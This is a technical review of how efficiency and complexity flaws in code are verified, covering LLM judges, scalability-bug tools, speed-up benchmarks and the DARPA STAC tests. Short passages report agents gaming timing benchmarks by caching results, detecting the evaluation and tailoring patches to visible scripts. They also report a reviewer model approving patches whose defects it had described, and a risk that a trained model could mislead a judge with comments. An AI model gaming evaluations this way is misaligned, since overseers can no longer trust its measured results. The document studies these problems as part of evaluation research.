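Model judges can also be unreliable when they compare two programs. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested them on pairs of answers to programming tasks. The two best methods were right about 65% of the time on translated code, but on newly written code even the best struggled to reach 50%. Reversing the order of the two answers often changed the verdict. The study tested judgments of general quality, not efficiency, and used models that are now old, but a developer can easily check whether order affects any judge by asking twice, once in each order.

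### BigO(Bench)

Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, tested whether models can name a program's complexity class and write programs in a required class. They started from 3,105 contest problems with about 1.19 million correct Python solutions. That was far too many to analyse by hand, so they inferred each solution's class from runs:

1. A language model writes code that splits a problem's input into separate arguments, such as a number and a list.
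2. The system enlarges these arguments, separately and together, to as much as 3,000 times their original size.
3. It runs the solution on each input and records the time and peak memory.
4. It fits a fixed set of growth curves to the measurements and picks the one that fits best, with a preference for simple ones.

Like other results from growth curves, these labels can miss the worst case. In samples of 125 solutions each, they matched a human's answer in 84% of cases for run time and 82% for memory. A judge that always agreed with the human would score only about 84% against them on run time.

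The run-time test uses 311 problems, each with solutions in more than one time complexity class. In the first task, a model reads a problem and a human solution and names the solution's class. In the second, it has to write a solution that passes the tests and whose measured run time grows as a required class predicts. The table shows results for single attempts. The baseline for the first task is to always answer O(n). The baseline for the second is an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, which was not told the required class.

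| Model | Solves the problem, any class (%) | Names the class (%) | Names the most efficient class (%) | Names every class of a problem (%) | Writes code in the required class (%) | Writes code in the most efficient class (%) | Writes code in every class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.3 | 39.5 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 19.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 57.7 | 69.7 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
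| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 41.4 | 29.2 | 46.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80.0 | 63.1 | 74.5 | 41.1 | 33.5 | 51.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0 | 61.3 | 70.5 | 39.0 | 29.1 | 43.5 | 6.5 |

Nemotron-Ultra solved far more problems than GPT-4o but was only about five points better at naming complexity classes. On the most efficient solutions, GPT-4o barely beat the baseline of always answering O(n), because so many of those solutions are linear. The models did even worse on memory, where always answering O(n) was right 45.4% of the time and 12 of the 14 models scored lower.

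The very low scores in the last column understate the models' ability. The models often wrote the fastest solution when the task required a slower one, even though adding an unnecessary sort can turn a linear program into an n log n one. Developers rarely need slower code, so the column for the most efficient class is a better guide to the models' ability.

Some models classified a program as constant-time because the contest rules limited the size of its input, so Chambon and colleagues told them to assume that inputs could grow without limit. A developer who wants to know whether a service can handle up to 10,000 items should instead ask the model about that limit, since a complexity class alone isn't enough to tell.

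All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *CWM* (2025) reports that Meta's CWM, which also appeared in the experiments on speed rewards, later came second on the benchmark's public leaderboard for naming every run-time class of a problem. It did less well on memory.

### CodeComplex and newer models

*CodeComplex* (Baik, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,800 contest programs, half in Java and half in Python. Three human annotators separately sorted the programs into seven complexity classes, from constant to exponential, and then settled their disagreements. An older Java dataset, introduced in *Learning based Methods for Code Runtime Complexity Prediction* (2019), had only 932 programs in five classes.

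In February 2024, ChatGPT 4.0 named the right class for 56.9% of the test programs. Baik and colleagues also gave partial credit for near misses. They numbered the classes from 1 to 7 in order of growth and scored each answer as

1 − |p − r|/7,

where p is the predicted class and r the right one. ChatGPT 4.0 averaged 88.6% on this scale. That sounds better than it is, because if all seven classes were equally common, always answering n log n would score 75.5%.

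The formula also weights all one-step errors equally. On 100,000 items, mistaking an n log n program for a linear one means underestimating its running time by a factor of about 17. Mistaking a quadratic program for an n log n one, which is the error a verifier mainly needs to avoid, means underestimating it by a factor of about 6,000.

Further training on CodeComplex raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 44.2% to 92.9%. After similar training for BigO(Bench), the share of problems on which the same model named every run-time class rose only from 33.8% to 36.5%. Part of the difference may be that CodeComplex contains many solutions to the same problems, so a model can learn which class usually goes with which problem, a risk that Baik and colleagues acknowledge. Recognising the problem helps much less on BigO(Bench), which tests several classes per problem.

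The most recent results come from *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026), which joins Python programs from CodeComplex into chains where each program's output is the next one's input. The model had to name the time complexity class of the whole chain in a single reply, without running any code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 80 tasks at each chain length.

| Model | 1 program | 2 programs | 3 programs | 10 programs |
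|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With 80 tasks, each of the larger models' scores is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the gap between GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3 could be chance. The decline in scores from one program to ten is too large to be chance. Qwen3.5-9B usually ran out of its allowance before giving an answer.

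Chains of programs are hard to judge because a model has to track the size of the data as well as the running time of each program. Suppose the first program turns 1,000 items into a list of all their pairs, about a million, and the second sorts that list. Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 steps, but sorting a million takes about 20 million. If the model misjudges how much data one program produces, it gets the input size wrong for every later program.

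Fang and colleagues kept only chains whose overall class differed from their slowest part's class, so a model could not succeed just by finding that part. Ordinary software is probably easier in this respect, though it usually has far more than ten parts.

The scores on single programs may be a little too low, because Fang and colleagues showed the models only the code, and some labels depend on facts that aren't in it. Baik and colleagues describe a program that loops over a list of strings and looks linear, but its correct label is constant because the contest problem guarantees that there are three strings.

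### Where the estimates go wrong

Some errors are plain slips in reasoning. One model in Baik and colleagues' study correctly found that a program ran a single binary search, which takes about log n steps, and otherwise did a constant amount of work. It then concluded that the program was linear. Other mistakes come from costs that the code doesn't show. Chambon and colleagues give several short Python examples, including the following one, which counts how many items of one collection appear in another:

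```python
hits = sum(x in seen for x in xs)
```

If `seen` is a list, Python may search all of it for every `x`. With 100,000 items in each collection and no matches, that is ten billion comparisons. If `seen` is a set, Python normally needs only about 100,000 quick lookups. The line that checks for `x` is the same in both cases, and `seen` may be declared in another file.

The cost can also depend on how an implementation of the language works. This code builds a string one character at a time:

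```python
s = ""
for c in chars:
    t = s
    s += c
```

CPython's shortcut for appending to strings would normally make this loop linear, but the line `t = s` disables it. Because `t` still refers to the old string, CPython has to copy the string each time. A model has to know this detail to see that `t = s`, which does no useful work, makes the loop quadratic.

Models can also confuse the average case with the worst case:

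```python
seen = set()
for x in xs:
    seen.add(x)
```

A Python set is a hash table, so this loop takes linear time on average but quadratic time under an attack like Crosby and Wallach's, which forces hash collisions. A model that classifies the loop as linear is therefore wrong about the worst case. BigO(Bench)'s measurements could also miss the worst case, because enlarging the input at random would almost never produce those collisions. The benchmark would then mark the correct answer, O(n²), as wrong.

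### Performance defects in code review

A model reviewing a code change has to find a flaw without knowing that there is one. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took known bugs in open-source Python projects, traced each to the change that introduced it, and asked AI reviewers to examine that change. The best systems found about a third of the 174 bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way.

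The benchmark has a label for performance defects but probably contains few of them. A language model first removed everything that was not a fix for incorrect behaviour, and its instructions listed "performance improvements" among the things to remove. The labels also split scale-dependent failures, with slow responses under performance and memory leaks under reliability. Pereira and colleagues draw no conclusions from groups of fewer than ten bugs, and none of their main findings is about performance.

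The first version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), reported that every reviewer did best on performance and reliability defects. That is encouraging, but if there were only five performance defects, finding one more would raise the score by 20 percentage points. Measuring this reliably would require a collection of changes known to have caused slowdowns or excessive memory use.

Reviewers can also notice a defect and approve the code anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave plausible but wrong patches to Claude 5.5 models. In one setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 of them, and 16 of those reviews described the defect. These were functional errors, but the same could easily happen with performance. A reviewer might notice a quadratic loop and approve it on the assumption that the lists will stay short. A verifier that reads only the final verdict would miss the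 reviewer's comment about the loop.

### Arguments for and against model judges

A language model is cheap to run, and it can read code that no test reaches. HotFuzz could call only about 30% of the methods it was given, but a model can read the rest without building any input for them. It can also explain why it flagged a piece of code and suggest an input that would confirm the problem.

Judging efficiency with a language model instead of measuring it saves less computation than it seems, at least for short contest programs. Chambon and colleagues used about 180,000 processor hours for all their experiments. Even if labelling took all of that time, each solution needed about nine minutes. A lighter version needed a tenth of the computation and reproduced 96.6% of the run-time labels. At Beam's rate of about 41 attempts a second, the lighter version would keep roughly 2,200 processors busy.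 That is a lot of computation, but far less than fuzzing every attempt would take.

The main objection to using a language model to judge efficiency is that its verdict isn't based on any measurement. ShadowProbe found only 7.2% of the flaws in Python's email module when it had to classify functions without running them. If a judge wrongly says that a program runs in linear time, its answer looks the same as a correct one, whereas running the program produces timings that someone else can check.

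A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. A model that treats a slow library call as fast when it writes a loop will probably do so again when it reviews the loop. We can't tell from BigO(Bench) and CodeComplex how common this is, because people wrote the programs whose complexity the models had to classify. A judge from another developer might help, but models trained on much the same public code could make the same mistakes.

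Using the judge's opinion as a code reward makes its errors more harmful. If the judge regularly mistakes one kind of slow code for fast code, the model in training will learn to write more of that slow code. Comments in the code can also mislead the judge. Baik and colleagues removed comments from their programs because models could use them to guess the class. A model in training writes its own comments, so a judge that reads them may reward a claim about speed instead of the code's actual speed.

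These objections matter less if the model only suggests what to test, as in ShadowProbe and WEDGE, and the verdict depends on measurements. A wrong suggestion then wastes some computing time but doesn't lower the reward of a sound program. Slow code that the model doesn't flag can still pass, unless an ordinary stress test exposes it.

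## Failures that need a whole system or a long run

Some programs fail only after hours of use, under many simultaneous requests, with a full database or on hundreds of machines. Every function call in such a program can be quick and use little memory, so a stress test or judge that checks one function at a time is unlikely to find the problem.

### Leaks, queues and repeated queries

Suppose a web service keeps 1 kilobyte of data from every request and never releases it. At 1,000 requests a second, it leaks 3.6 gigabytes an hour, so with 8 gigabytes free it runs out of memory after about two hours and 13 minutes. During a test suite that sends 200 requests, it leaks only 200 kilobytes, which is easy to miss among the ordinary variation in memory use. Memory-guided fuzzing wouldn't help either, because every request leaks the same amount.

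A verifier can speed up the leak by replaying 100,000 requests as fast as the service can handle them. Memory use, recorded after every 10,000 requests, rises by about 10 megabytes each time, which gives a growth curve with the number of requests as the input size. A cache that is still filling produces the same curve at first, so the run has to be long enough for a healthy cache to level off. If the leak comes from a job that runs once an hour, sending more requests won't speed it up, and the verifier has to speed up the program's clock instead.

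Queues depend on how quickly requests arrive. Take a server that handles one request at a time in 10 milliseconds on average, so its limit is 100 a second. In the standard textbook model, where arrivals are random and handling times vary, the average time from arrival to answer is

s / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the time that the server is busy. At 50 requests a second this is 20 milliseconds, at 90 it is 100 milliseconds, and at 99 it is a full second. At 110, the queue grows by ten requests every second. After an hour, 36,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes six minutes. A test that sends one request at a time measures about 10 milliseconds whatever the traffic will be.

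Another common failure is sending a separate database query for each item in a list. A page that lists orders with customers' names might fetch the orders with one query and then look up each order's customer with another, making n + 1 queries for n orders. At 1 millisecond per query, a test with 3 orders takes 4 milliseconds, but a page with 10,000 orders takes about 10 seconds. Like other time spent waiting, this delay doesn't show up in an instruction count, but counting queries easily catches the problem, since the page makes 4 queries for 3 orders and 31 for 30. A single query that joins the two tables would replace them all.

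### Costs that rise with the number of machines

Cassandra is a database that spreads its data over many machines, called nodes. Every second, each node passes on news about the others, and it marks another node as dead if it has heard nothing recent about it. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) describes how this arrangement kept breaking in large clusters. A customer could add 50 nodes to a cluster of 50 without trouble, but adding 200 to a cluster of 200 made it unstable. The nodes had to recalculate which of them owned which data, which took on the order of N³ steps for N nodes, so ten times as many nodes meant about a thousand times as much work.

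In the researchers' tests, processing the news took between 0.001 and 4 seconds. If it takes longer than the one second between rounds, news piles up. The nodes then pass on old news and mark working nodes as dead, then as alive again when newer messages arrive. Meanwhile, users can't reach some of their data.

Cassandra's developers reduced the calculation to roughly N² steps, but soon afterwards they divided each node into as many as 256 virtual ones. With 256 times as many nodes, an N² calculation takes about 65,000 times as many steps. They redesigned the calculation and, about a year later, moved it to a separate thread, where it held a lock that blocked the news again.

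Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues studied 38 such bugs in seven systems. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) covers a larger collection of 55, all from reports about clusters of 100 to 1,900 nodes. Loops over data that grows with the system caused 52 of them. Of these, 40 were in background operations that run rarely, such as adding or removing nodes, and only 12 were in ordinary reads and writes. The bugs took a month to fix on average, partly because many developers had no large cluster to test on. A later thesis, *Towards Scale-Checkable Systems* (2022), covers more than 350 such faults in ten systems.

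A symptom can't be extrapolated from small clusters if it never appears in them. If no live nodes are wrongly declared dead in clusters of 10, 20 and 30 nodes, there is no trend to extend. However, the data behind the symptom does grow at these sizes. ScaleCheck adds nodes one at a time, up to about 30, records which lists and tables in memory get longer, and then searches the code for loops over them. In Cassandra, one set of nested loops was spread over ten functions and more than a thousand lines.

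ScaleCheck found 131 loops of this kind in Cassandra and 92 in HDFS, the file system of the data-processing software Hadoop. Many are harmless, so developers still have to write a test for each one and run it at full scale.

### Hundreds of nodes on one PC

To run those tests cheaply, Stuardo and colleagues put all the nodes on one PC with 16 cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. When they ran 50 copies of Cassandra as separate programs, the PC spent so much time switching between them that messages were delayed too much. They therefore ran every node inside one program, passed messages without using the operating system's network code, and replaced each node's own queues and threads with shared ones. That raised the limit to about 130 nodes, beyond which the nodes' heavy calculations competed for the processor.

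ScaleCheck gets round this by replacing the calculations with pauses. During a recording run, it stores the input, output and duration of each heavy function, along with the order of the messages. In later runs, the function sleeps for the recorded time and returns the recorded output. Sleeping takes almost no processor time, so the PC can imitate 512 nodes.

For one Cassandra bug, a real deployment of 256 nodes produced about 2,000 false deaths. The PC produced 21,000 without the pauses and close to 2,000 with them. Recording took two hours. Each replay took 15 minutes, about as long as a test on the real cluster. The paper describes the recording inconsistently, as a run on a real cluster in one place and as a run on one machine elsewhere.

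The method reproduced ten known bugs and found four new ones. In one of the new ones, HDFS's coordinating machine executes about

N × (85B + 17)

lines of code while holding a lock that blocks all other work, where N is the number of nodes and B is the number of data blocks on each. A test with three nodes and ten blocks on each executes 2,601 lines. With 512 nodes and 10,000 blocks on each, the formula gives 435 million, and the machine stopped responding for more than 40 seconds. Developers had been looking for this bug for four weeks after it affected a customer.

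ScaleCheck imitates the number of nodes and the time they spend calculating. It misses failures caused by heavy traffic, large amounts of data, or competition for disks and memory. Each replay follows one recorded order of messages, so a failure that needs a different order won't appear. ScaleCheck's 512 nodes are also well short of the 1,900 in one of the bug reports.

### Uneven work late in a data-processing job

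Systems such as Apache Spark split a large dataset into parts and process them in parallel. If three parts take 30 seconds and the fourth takes seven minutes, the job takes seven minutes. A part may be slow because it received far more records than the others, or because it contains a single record that needs unusual amounts of time or memory. Developers usually test with a small sample of the data, which probably won't include such a record.

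*PerfGen* (Wang, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) searches for inputs that cause this imbalance. In the paper's main example, a job reads numbers from a text file, groups equal numbers, and applies a function whose running time depends on a number's Collatz sequence. To build the sequence, the program repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. For a sequence of i steps, the function does on the order of i⁴ operations. The number 3 needs 7 steps and takes a millisecond, while 27 needs 111 steps and takes 4.9 seconds.

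A fuzzer that changes characters in the text file has trouble reaching this function. Changing "10" to "1a", for instance, makes the job stop with an error before it gets there, and every attempt has to run the whole job from the start. PerfGen runs the job once up to the suspected function, then fuzzes only that function, using data of the right type. When it finds data that triggers a slowdown, it needs an input file that would produce that data. A language model writes the code that creates this file, and the code only has to be approximately right. If an earlier step averages students' grades, for instance, the code can invent one student with the average grade. PerfGen then runs the whole job on the new file and, if the slowdown doesn't appear, continues fuzzing from there.

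PerfGen took 84 seconds to find a slow input for the Collatz job, compared with 15.6 minutes for a version that always fuzzed the whole job. On six other targets, PerfGen took between 3.5 and 6.4 minutes, while the other version found nothing in four hours. In all seven cases, the first file that PerfGen built by working backwards caused the slowdown. Running the whole job on that file also avoids the false alarms that HotFuzz raised by calling methods with values they never receive in practice.

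A user still has to tell PerfGen which function to suspect and what counts as a slowdown. Wang and colleagues ran everything on one six-core computer, so their results don't cover delays from moving data between machines.

### Speeding up whole repositories

Several benchmarks test whether AI agents can make real software projects faster. Each task gives the agent an open-source project as it was before a developer sped it up, and the benchmark compares the agent's patch with the developer's. In *SWE-fficiency*, the workloads run on a single machine and take 4.5 seconds on average and 257 seconds at most. These benchmarks therefore cover slow code spread across a large project, but not leaks that take hours or failures that need a cluster.

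Shetty, Jain and colleagues, in *GSO*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, and the makers of *SWE-Perf* chose their workloads in different ways:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Workload | What the developer's change had to achieve | How the agent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Tests generated by a language model, some hidden from the agent | Usually at least 1.2 times the original speed | Passes if correct and at least 95% of the developer's speed-up |
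| SWE-Perf | 140 | The project's own unit tests | A statistically supported gain of more than 5% | Size of the statistically supported gain |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Scripts that the researchers wrote from the discussion of each change | A gain of more than twice the standard deviation of the run times | The agent's speed-up divided by the developer's |

Unit tests turned out to be a poor way to measure speedups. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-ran the developers' changes from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine, three times on each. Only 11 of the 140 changes in SWE-Perf, which uses unit tests, met the benchmark's own standard every time, compared with 39 of 102 for GSO and 411 of 498 for SWE-fficiency. The median SWE-Perf change saved 0.03% of the run time. Developers keep unit tests short, so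 these tests probably give the improved code too small a workload for a speedup to show.

Language models didn't reliably write better workloads. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write workloads, 47% of them showed no significant gain from a change that did make the project faster.

One GSO task involves a scale-dependent flaw in Pillow, a mature Python image library. Pillow took quadratic time to count the frames in a TIFF file. An agent rewrote the code to jump from one frame's header to the next, which takes linear time. The measured speed-up was only about 4.2 times, but it should be larger on files with more frames.

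### Correct patches and expert speed-ups

The SWE-fficiency results for 2025 models show that a patch can be correct but still far from good. The table gives the percentage of patches with each outcome.

| Model | Fails tests | Correct, but slower than before | Faster than before, but slower than the expert's | Faster than the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 11 | 33 | 21 |
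| GPT-5 | 18 | 4 | 32 | 46 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 9 | 1 | 47 | 43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 3 | 34 | 52 |

Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a correct patch for 91% of the tasks but beat the expert on only 43%. A verifier that ran only the correctness tests would give every correct patch the same reward, whether or not it beat the expert.

SWE-fficiency's headline score for Claude 4.5 Opus is 0.225, which sounds as if a typical patch achieved less than a quarter of the expert's speed-up. In fact the median patch achieved 98.6% of it. The score is a harmonic mean,

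N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N),

where N is the number of tasks and each r is the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's, with a minimum of 0.001. If an agent matched the expert on 497 tasks and fell to the minimum on one, its score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Chen and colleagues found that an agent's ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum in the denominator. This makes the score a poor guide to typical patches, but a verifier meant to catch rare, severe slowdowns might reasonably use something like it.

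Scores on GSO have risen quickly. In the original 2025 tests, every model succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. GSO (2025) reported in its winter update that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, and Chen and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2% by April 2026. Agents still find fixing bugs much easier than matching an expert's speed-up. On the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the newer Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

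Part of the gap comes from agents stopping too early. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a summary of where the program spent its time, tested each patch, and had the agent improve it for up to five rounds. With GPT-5.1, the share of patches that matched the expert rose from 19.6% to 39.2% on GSO and from 26% to 74% on 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. The SWE-fficiency result may overstate the improvement, because that benchmark measures speed on the same script that the agent sees, whereas GSO also uses hidden tests.

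Ma and colleagues saw agents tailor patches to the visible script, for example by assuming data of a particular shape. Some agents also stored results between timing runs or tried to detect the evaluation, until the researchers blocked both. *HPCAgent-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark for scientific and machine-learning code, draws new inputs from secret seeds for each timing run. It flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions as suspicious.

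Memory gets less attention than speed. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, 2026) measured both on 102 expert changes, which reduced peak memory in 70.6% of tasks. Letting language models explore the repository and revise their patches made more of the patches correct but did not make the programs perform better.

### An audit of AI-written applications

A 2026 audit suggests that AI-written applications often lack resource limits. Xint, an automated security-testing product, examined new applications built from a careful specification, new ones built from a casual request, and an established program that the auditors had moved to a modern framework and then asked AI to make more secure. It found 434 exploitable flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*. The largest group was resource exhaustion and denial of service, with 93 flaws, followed by 88 cases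 in which users could reach data without permission.

Xint belongs to the security firm Theori, which sells this kind of testing and benefits if AI-written code looks unsafe. The audit also didn't include human-written applications for comparison, so it doesn't establish that AI makes these flaws more often. It does show a plausible cause, which is that the person requesting the application asked only for features and the AI didn't add limits on how often someone could use them.

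A scanner can find many of these flaws without heavy traffic. It can send a few dozen requests and see whether the server ever refuses one, or look for a limit in the source code. Xint's 30-minute scan of each application would be too short for the leak described above to cause a crash. At 1,000 requests a second, the service would have lost 1.8 of its 8 gigabytes in that time.

### The price of a realistic test

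The table estimates what it would take to check every program during training at Beam's rate of about 41 attempts a second. The times for queries, queues and leaks are rough assumptions based on the examples above. The time for the data-processing job is PerfGen's typical search time, and both times for cluster protocols come from ScaleCheck's figures for 256 nodes.

| Failure | What the verifier has to simulate | Time per program | Machines busy at once |
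|---|---|---|---|
| One query per record | A database with a few records, then ten times as many | 1 second | 41 |
| Growing queue | Peak traffic, with the database and other services connected | 1 minute | About 2,500, plus those for the other services |
| Slow leak | 100,000 requests | 100 seconds | About 4,100 |
| Uneven data-processing job | Slow inputs for one suspected function, then the whole job | 5 minutes | About 12,300 |
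| Cluster protocol, imitated on one PC | 256 nodes, recorded once and replayed once | 2 hours 15 minutes | About 332,000 |
| Cluster protocol, real machines | 256 nodes | 15 minutes | About 9.4 million |

A single large test is affordable. Shi, Gan and Wang (2018) put the price of renting 100 machines for an hour at about $100, so 256 machines for 15 minutes would cost about $64. Running one such test for each of 100 million training attempts would cost $6.4 billion. A developer could still run the test before each release, or on a small sample of the programs a model writes.

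ScaleCheck requires manual work as well as computing time. Stuardo and colleagues had to change between 179 and 918 lines in each system before ScaleCheck could run it. They also wrote the tests for suspicious loops by hand, because they knew of no tool that could write such tests automatically for large distributed systems. At publication they had covered 57 of the 131 loops in Cassandra. A code reward would need this preparation for every new system that a model writes.

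## The DARPA tests of tools for finding complexity flaws

From 2015 to 2019, DARPA's STAC programme tested how far tools could take over the manual work of finding complexity flaws. It paid some teams to write programs with these flaws, others to build tools for finding them, and one team of skilled analysts to look for the same flaws with existing software. HotFuzz and Singularity also used STAC's test programs.

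### Planted and accidental flaws

Someone who plants a flaw in a program knows where it is and can demonstrate it with an input. They can also write a second version of the program without the flaw, so that the test measures false alarms as well. With accidental flaws, like those in Python's email module used to test ShadowProbe, researchers first have to find the flaws themselves and may overlook some.

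The drawback of planted flaws is that the people who write them have the checker in mind. In ordinary software, nobody picks a slow method because a tool is likely to miss it. A low score on planted flaws may mean only that the people who wrote them knew what the tools tend to miss, and a high score may mean that they kept to textbook cases. The organisers also decide how many programs contain a flaw. In DARPA's last test, half of the questions concerned a flawed program, whereas the known flaws in the email module affect 69 of its 529 functions, or 13%.

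### The teams and the questions

DARPA's Space/Time Analysis for Cybersecurity (STAC) programme aimed to let analysts get through tens of thousands or even millions of lines of code an hour instead of thousands, according to the agency's overview, *STAC*. The programme covered both complexity flaws and side channels. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as a program's response time or the size of its messages, that reveals a secret. Side channels have little to do with scale, but the published results often combine them with complexity flaws.

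CyberPoint International and Raytheon BBN Technologies wrote the challenge programs in Java and described the work in *Complexity and Side-Channel Adversarial Integrated Defects (CASCAID)* (2019) and *Developing Algorithms That Leak or Explode in Complexity (DALEC)* (2019), respectively. Research teams, mostly from universities, developed the analysis tools. Two Six Labs was the control team, and its final report is *Baselining Algorithmic and Side-Channel Issues with Challenges Exploitation (BASIC)* (2019). In a series of tests called engagements, the teams received compiled programs and had to determine whether each contained a certain kind of flaw.

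DARPA defined a program as having a complexity flaw if an attacker could make it exceed a resource limit by sending fewer bytes than an input budget allowed. In an early exercise by Raytheon BBN Technologies, the program was a hash table, the limit was 30 seconds and the budget was just under 5 million bytes. A harmless file took 1.4 seconds to process, while a file of the same size with 100,000 colliding keys took 42.5 seconds, so the program counted as flawed. With half the budget, the same program could have counted as not flawed, because the work caused by collisions grows quadratically and the attack would have taken only about 11 seconds.

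A single input within the stated budget proves a "yes", but a "no" requires ruling out every such input, and even the programs' authors sometimes got this wrong. CyberPoint International believed an attack on its voting program needed 4,542 bytes, so it set the budget at 4,000 to make the answer "no". The research teams made the attack fit by keeping one secure connection open instead of setting up a new one for each message.

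When testing time limits on network services, CyberPoint at first timed the attacker's own requests. DARPA later required that the attack slow down somebody else's request, so CyberPoint added a simulated ordinary user who kept sending requests during and after the attack. A verifier for a web service also needs to time other users' requests, since a slow reply to one abusive request does little harm if everyone else is still served promptly.

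### The control team's results

The table gives the control team's accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Engagement | Questions answered | Accuracy (%) | Compared with the research teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 71 | Not reported |
| 4 | 39 | 90 | Second highest |
| 5, working alone | 28 | 71 | Second highest |
| 5, after discussion with other teams | 28 | 89 | Second highest |
| 6 | 38 of 43 | 89 | Highest |
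| 7 | 60 | 77 | Below the research teams' joint answers |

The questions changed each time, so the drop from 89% to 77% doesn't mean the team got worse. For most of the programme, analysts with existing software matched or beat nearly all the teams developing new tools. After engagement 6, the organisers left these analysts out of the live round to see whether the research teams could match them by working together.

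Two Six Labs breaks down the results of engagement 7 by question type:

| Questions | Number | Correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, space | 18 | 14 | 78 |
| Complexity, time | 11 | 8 | 73 |
| Side channel, space | 11 | 9 | 82 |
| Side channel, time | 13 | 10 | 77 |
| Side channel, space and time | 7 | 5 | 71 |
| All types, flawed program | 30 | 16 | 53 |
| All types, program without the flaw | 30 | 30 | 100 |

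The control team correctly answered 22 of the 29 complexity questions (76%) and 24 of the 31 side-channel questions (77%). These scores don't support Raytheon BBN's view that complexity flaws were the easiest to detect. They are also less impressive than they look, because answering "no" every time would have scored 50% overall. All 14 errors were on questions about flawed programs, and seven of those questions were about complexity. If about half of the complexity questions involved a flawed program, the team found only about half of the complexity flaws.

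The team's "yes" answers were much more reliable than its "no" answers. The team said "yes" 17 times, always about a flawed program, and the organisers rejected only one of these, presumably because it described the wrong flaw. It said "no" 43 times and was wrong 13 times (30%).

As with ShadowProbe's precision, these rates depend on how common flaws are. If only one program in twenty had a flaw, the same miss rate would make about 2% of the "no" answers wrong. There were no false alarms among 30 sound programs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. If it were, and one program in twenty had a flaw, only about a fifth of the "yes" answers would be right.

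The research teams did better than the control team in engagement 7, but they were working together, and pooling answers helps whatever tools a team uses. In engagement 5, discussion with other teams had raised the control team's accuracy on complexity questions about space from 56% to at least 75%. CyberPoint adds that the control team lost two questions by misreading the wording about a side channel. On CyberPoint's other questions, the research teams did better on one and the control team on two. The research teams had a larger lead on Raytheon BBN's questions. These results are weak evidence that the new tools found more complexity flaws than skilled analysts could find without them.

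### Flaws that nobody had planted

Accidental flaws got into the test anyway. CyberPoint calls them its "greatest enemy" and had trouble with them in every engagement, more with complexity flaws than with side channels. A team needed to find only one flaw to answer a question correctly, so it could get full credit for an easy flaw that the program's author didn't know about. In engagement 7, all seven teams found the same unintended memory flaw in one program.

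CyberPoint argued that teams should have had to find every flaw. The organisers objected that they would then have to decide whether two reports described the same flaw.

The people who wrote these programs specialized in complexity flaws and knew that other experts would search their code, yet they kept introducing such flaws by mistake. CyberPoint ran simple off-the-shelf fuzzers every night for an extended period, which found a few of the unintended flaws but missed many. It also tried some of the research teams' tools and got no usable results.

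CyberPoint benefited most from writing down which restrictions the code enforces at each place where a program accepts input. Many of the accidental flaws came from unstated assumptions, such as that a number would be positive or would not be in scientific notation. A few characters of scientific notation can represent an enormous number, so limiting the length of the input doesn't limit how much work the program does, as in the slow addition that HotFuzz found in Java.

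### What worked and what stayed manual

The University of Utah's *Space/Time Analysis for Cybersecurity (STAC)* (2021) describes one of the few attempts to rely on static analysis alone. The team's main obstacle was that Java programs hand much of their code to libraries, which call it later. An analysis that skipped the libraries never reached this code, but following the program into the libraries proved too difficult. The team settled for a less precise analysis that can start anywhere in a program. They used it to draw a map of which methods call which, with the loops coloured by type. The analysis also showed which variables control how often each loop runs, but a person still had to judge which loops were dangerous.

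The University of Maryland's *Sound Over- & Under-Approximations of Complexity & Information Security (SOUCIS)* (2018) describes a way to combine measurement with proof. A tool called NumInv runs a program with a step counter and looks for a formula that fits the counts. A static verifier then tries to prove that the formula holds for every input. If the verifier finds a counterexample, NumInv uses it to look for a better formula. For the duplicate finder that compares each item with all earlier ones, the counts for one, two and three items would be 2, 8 and 18, which fit the formula 2n².

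The Maryland team had more trouble with full-sized Java programs. It needed a tool that works out the possible range of each number in a program, but found none that could handle all of Java, so it built its own. It also tried three existing tools for tracing where input or secret data can travel in a program, and each had serious limitations. To help people use the analyses together, the team built a shared workbench where analysts could start them, view the results and add notes.

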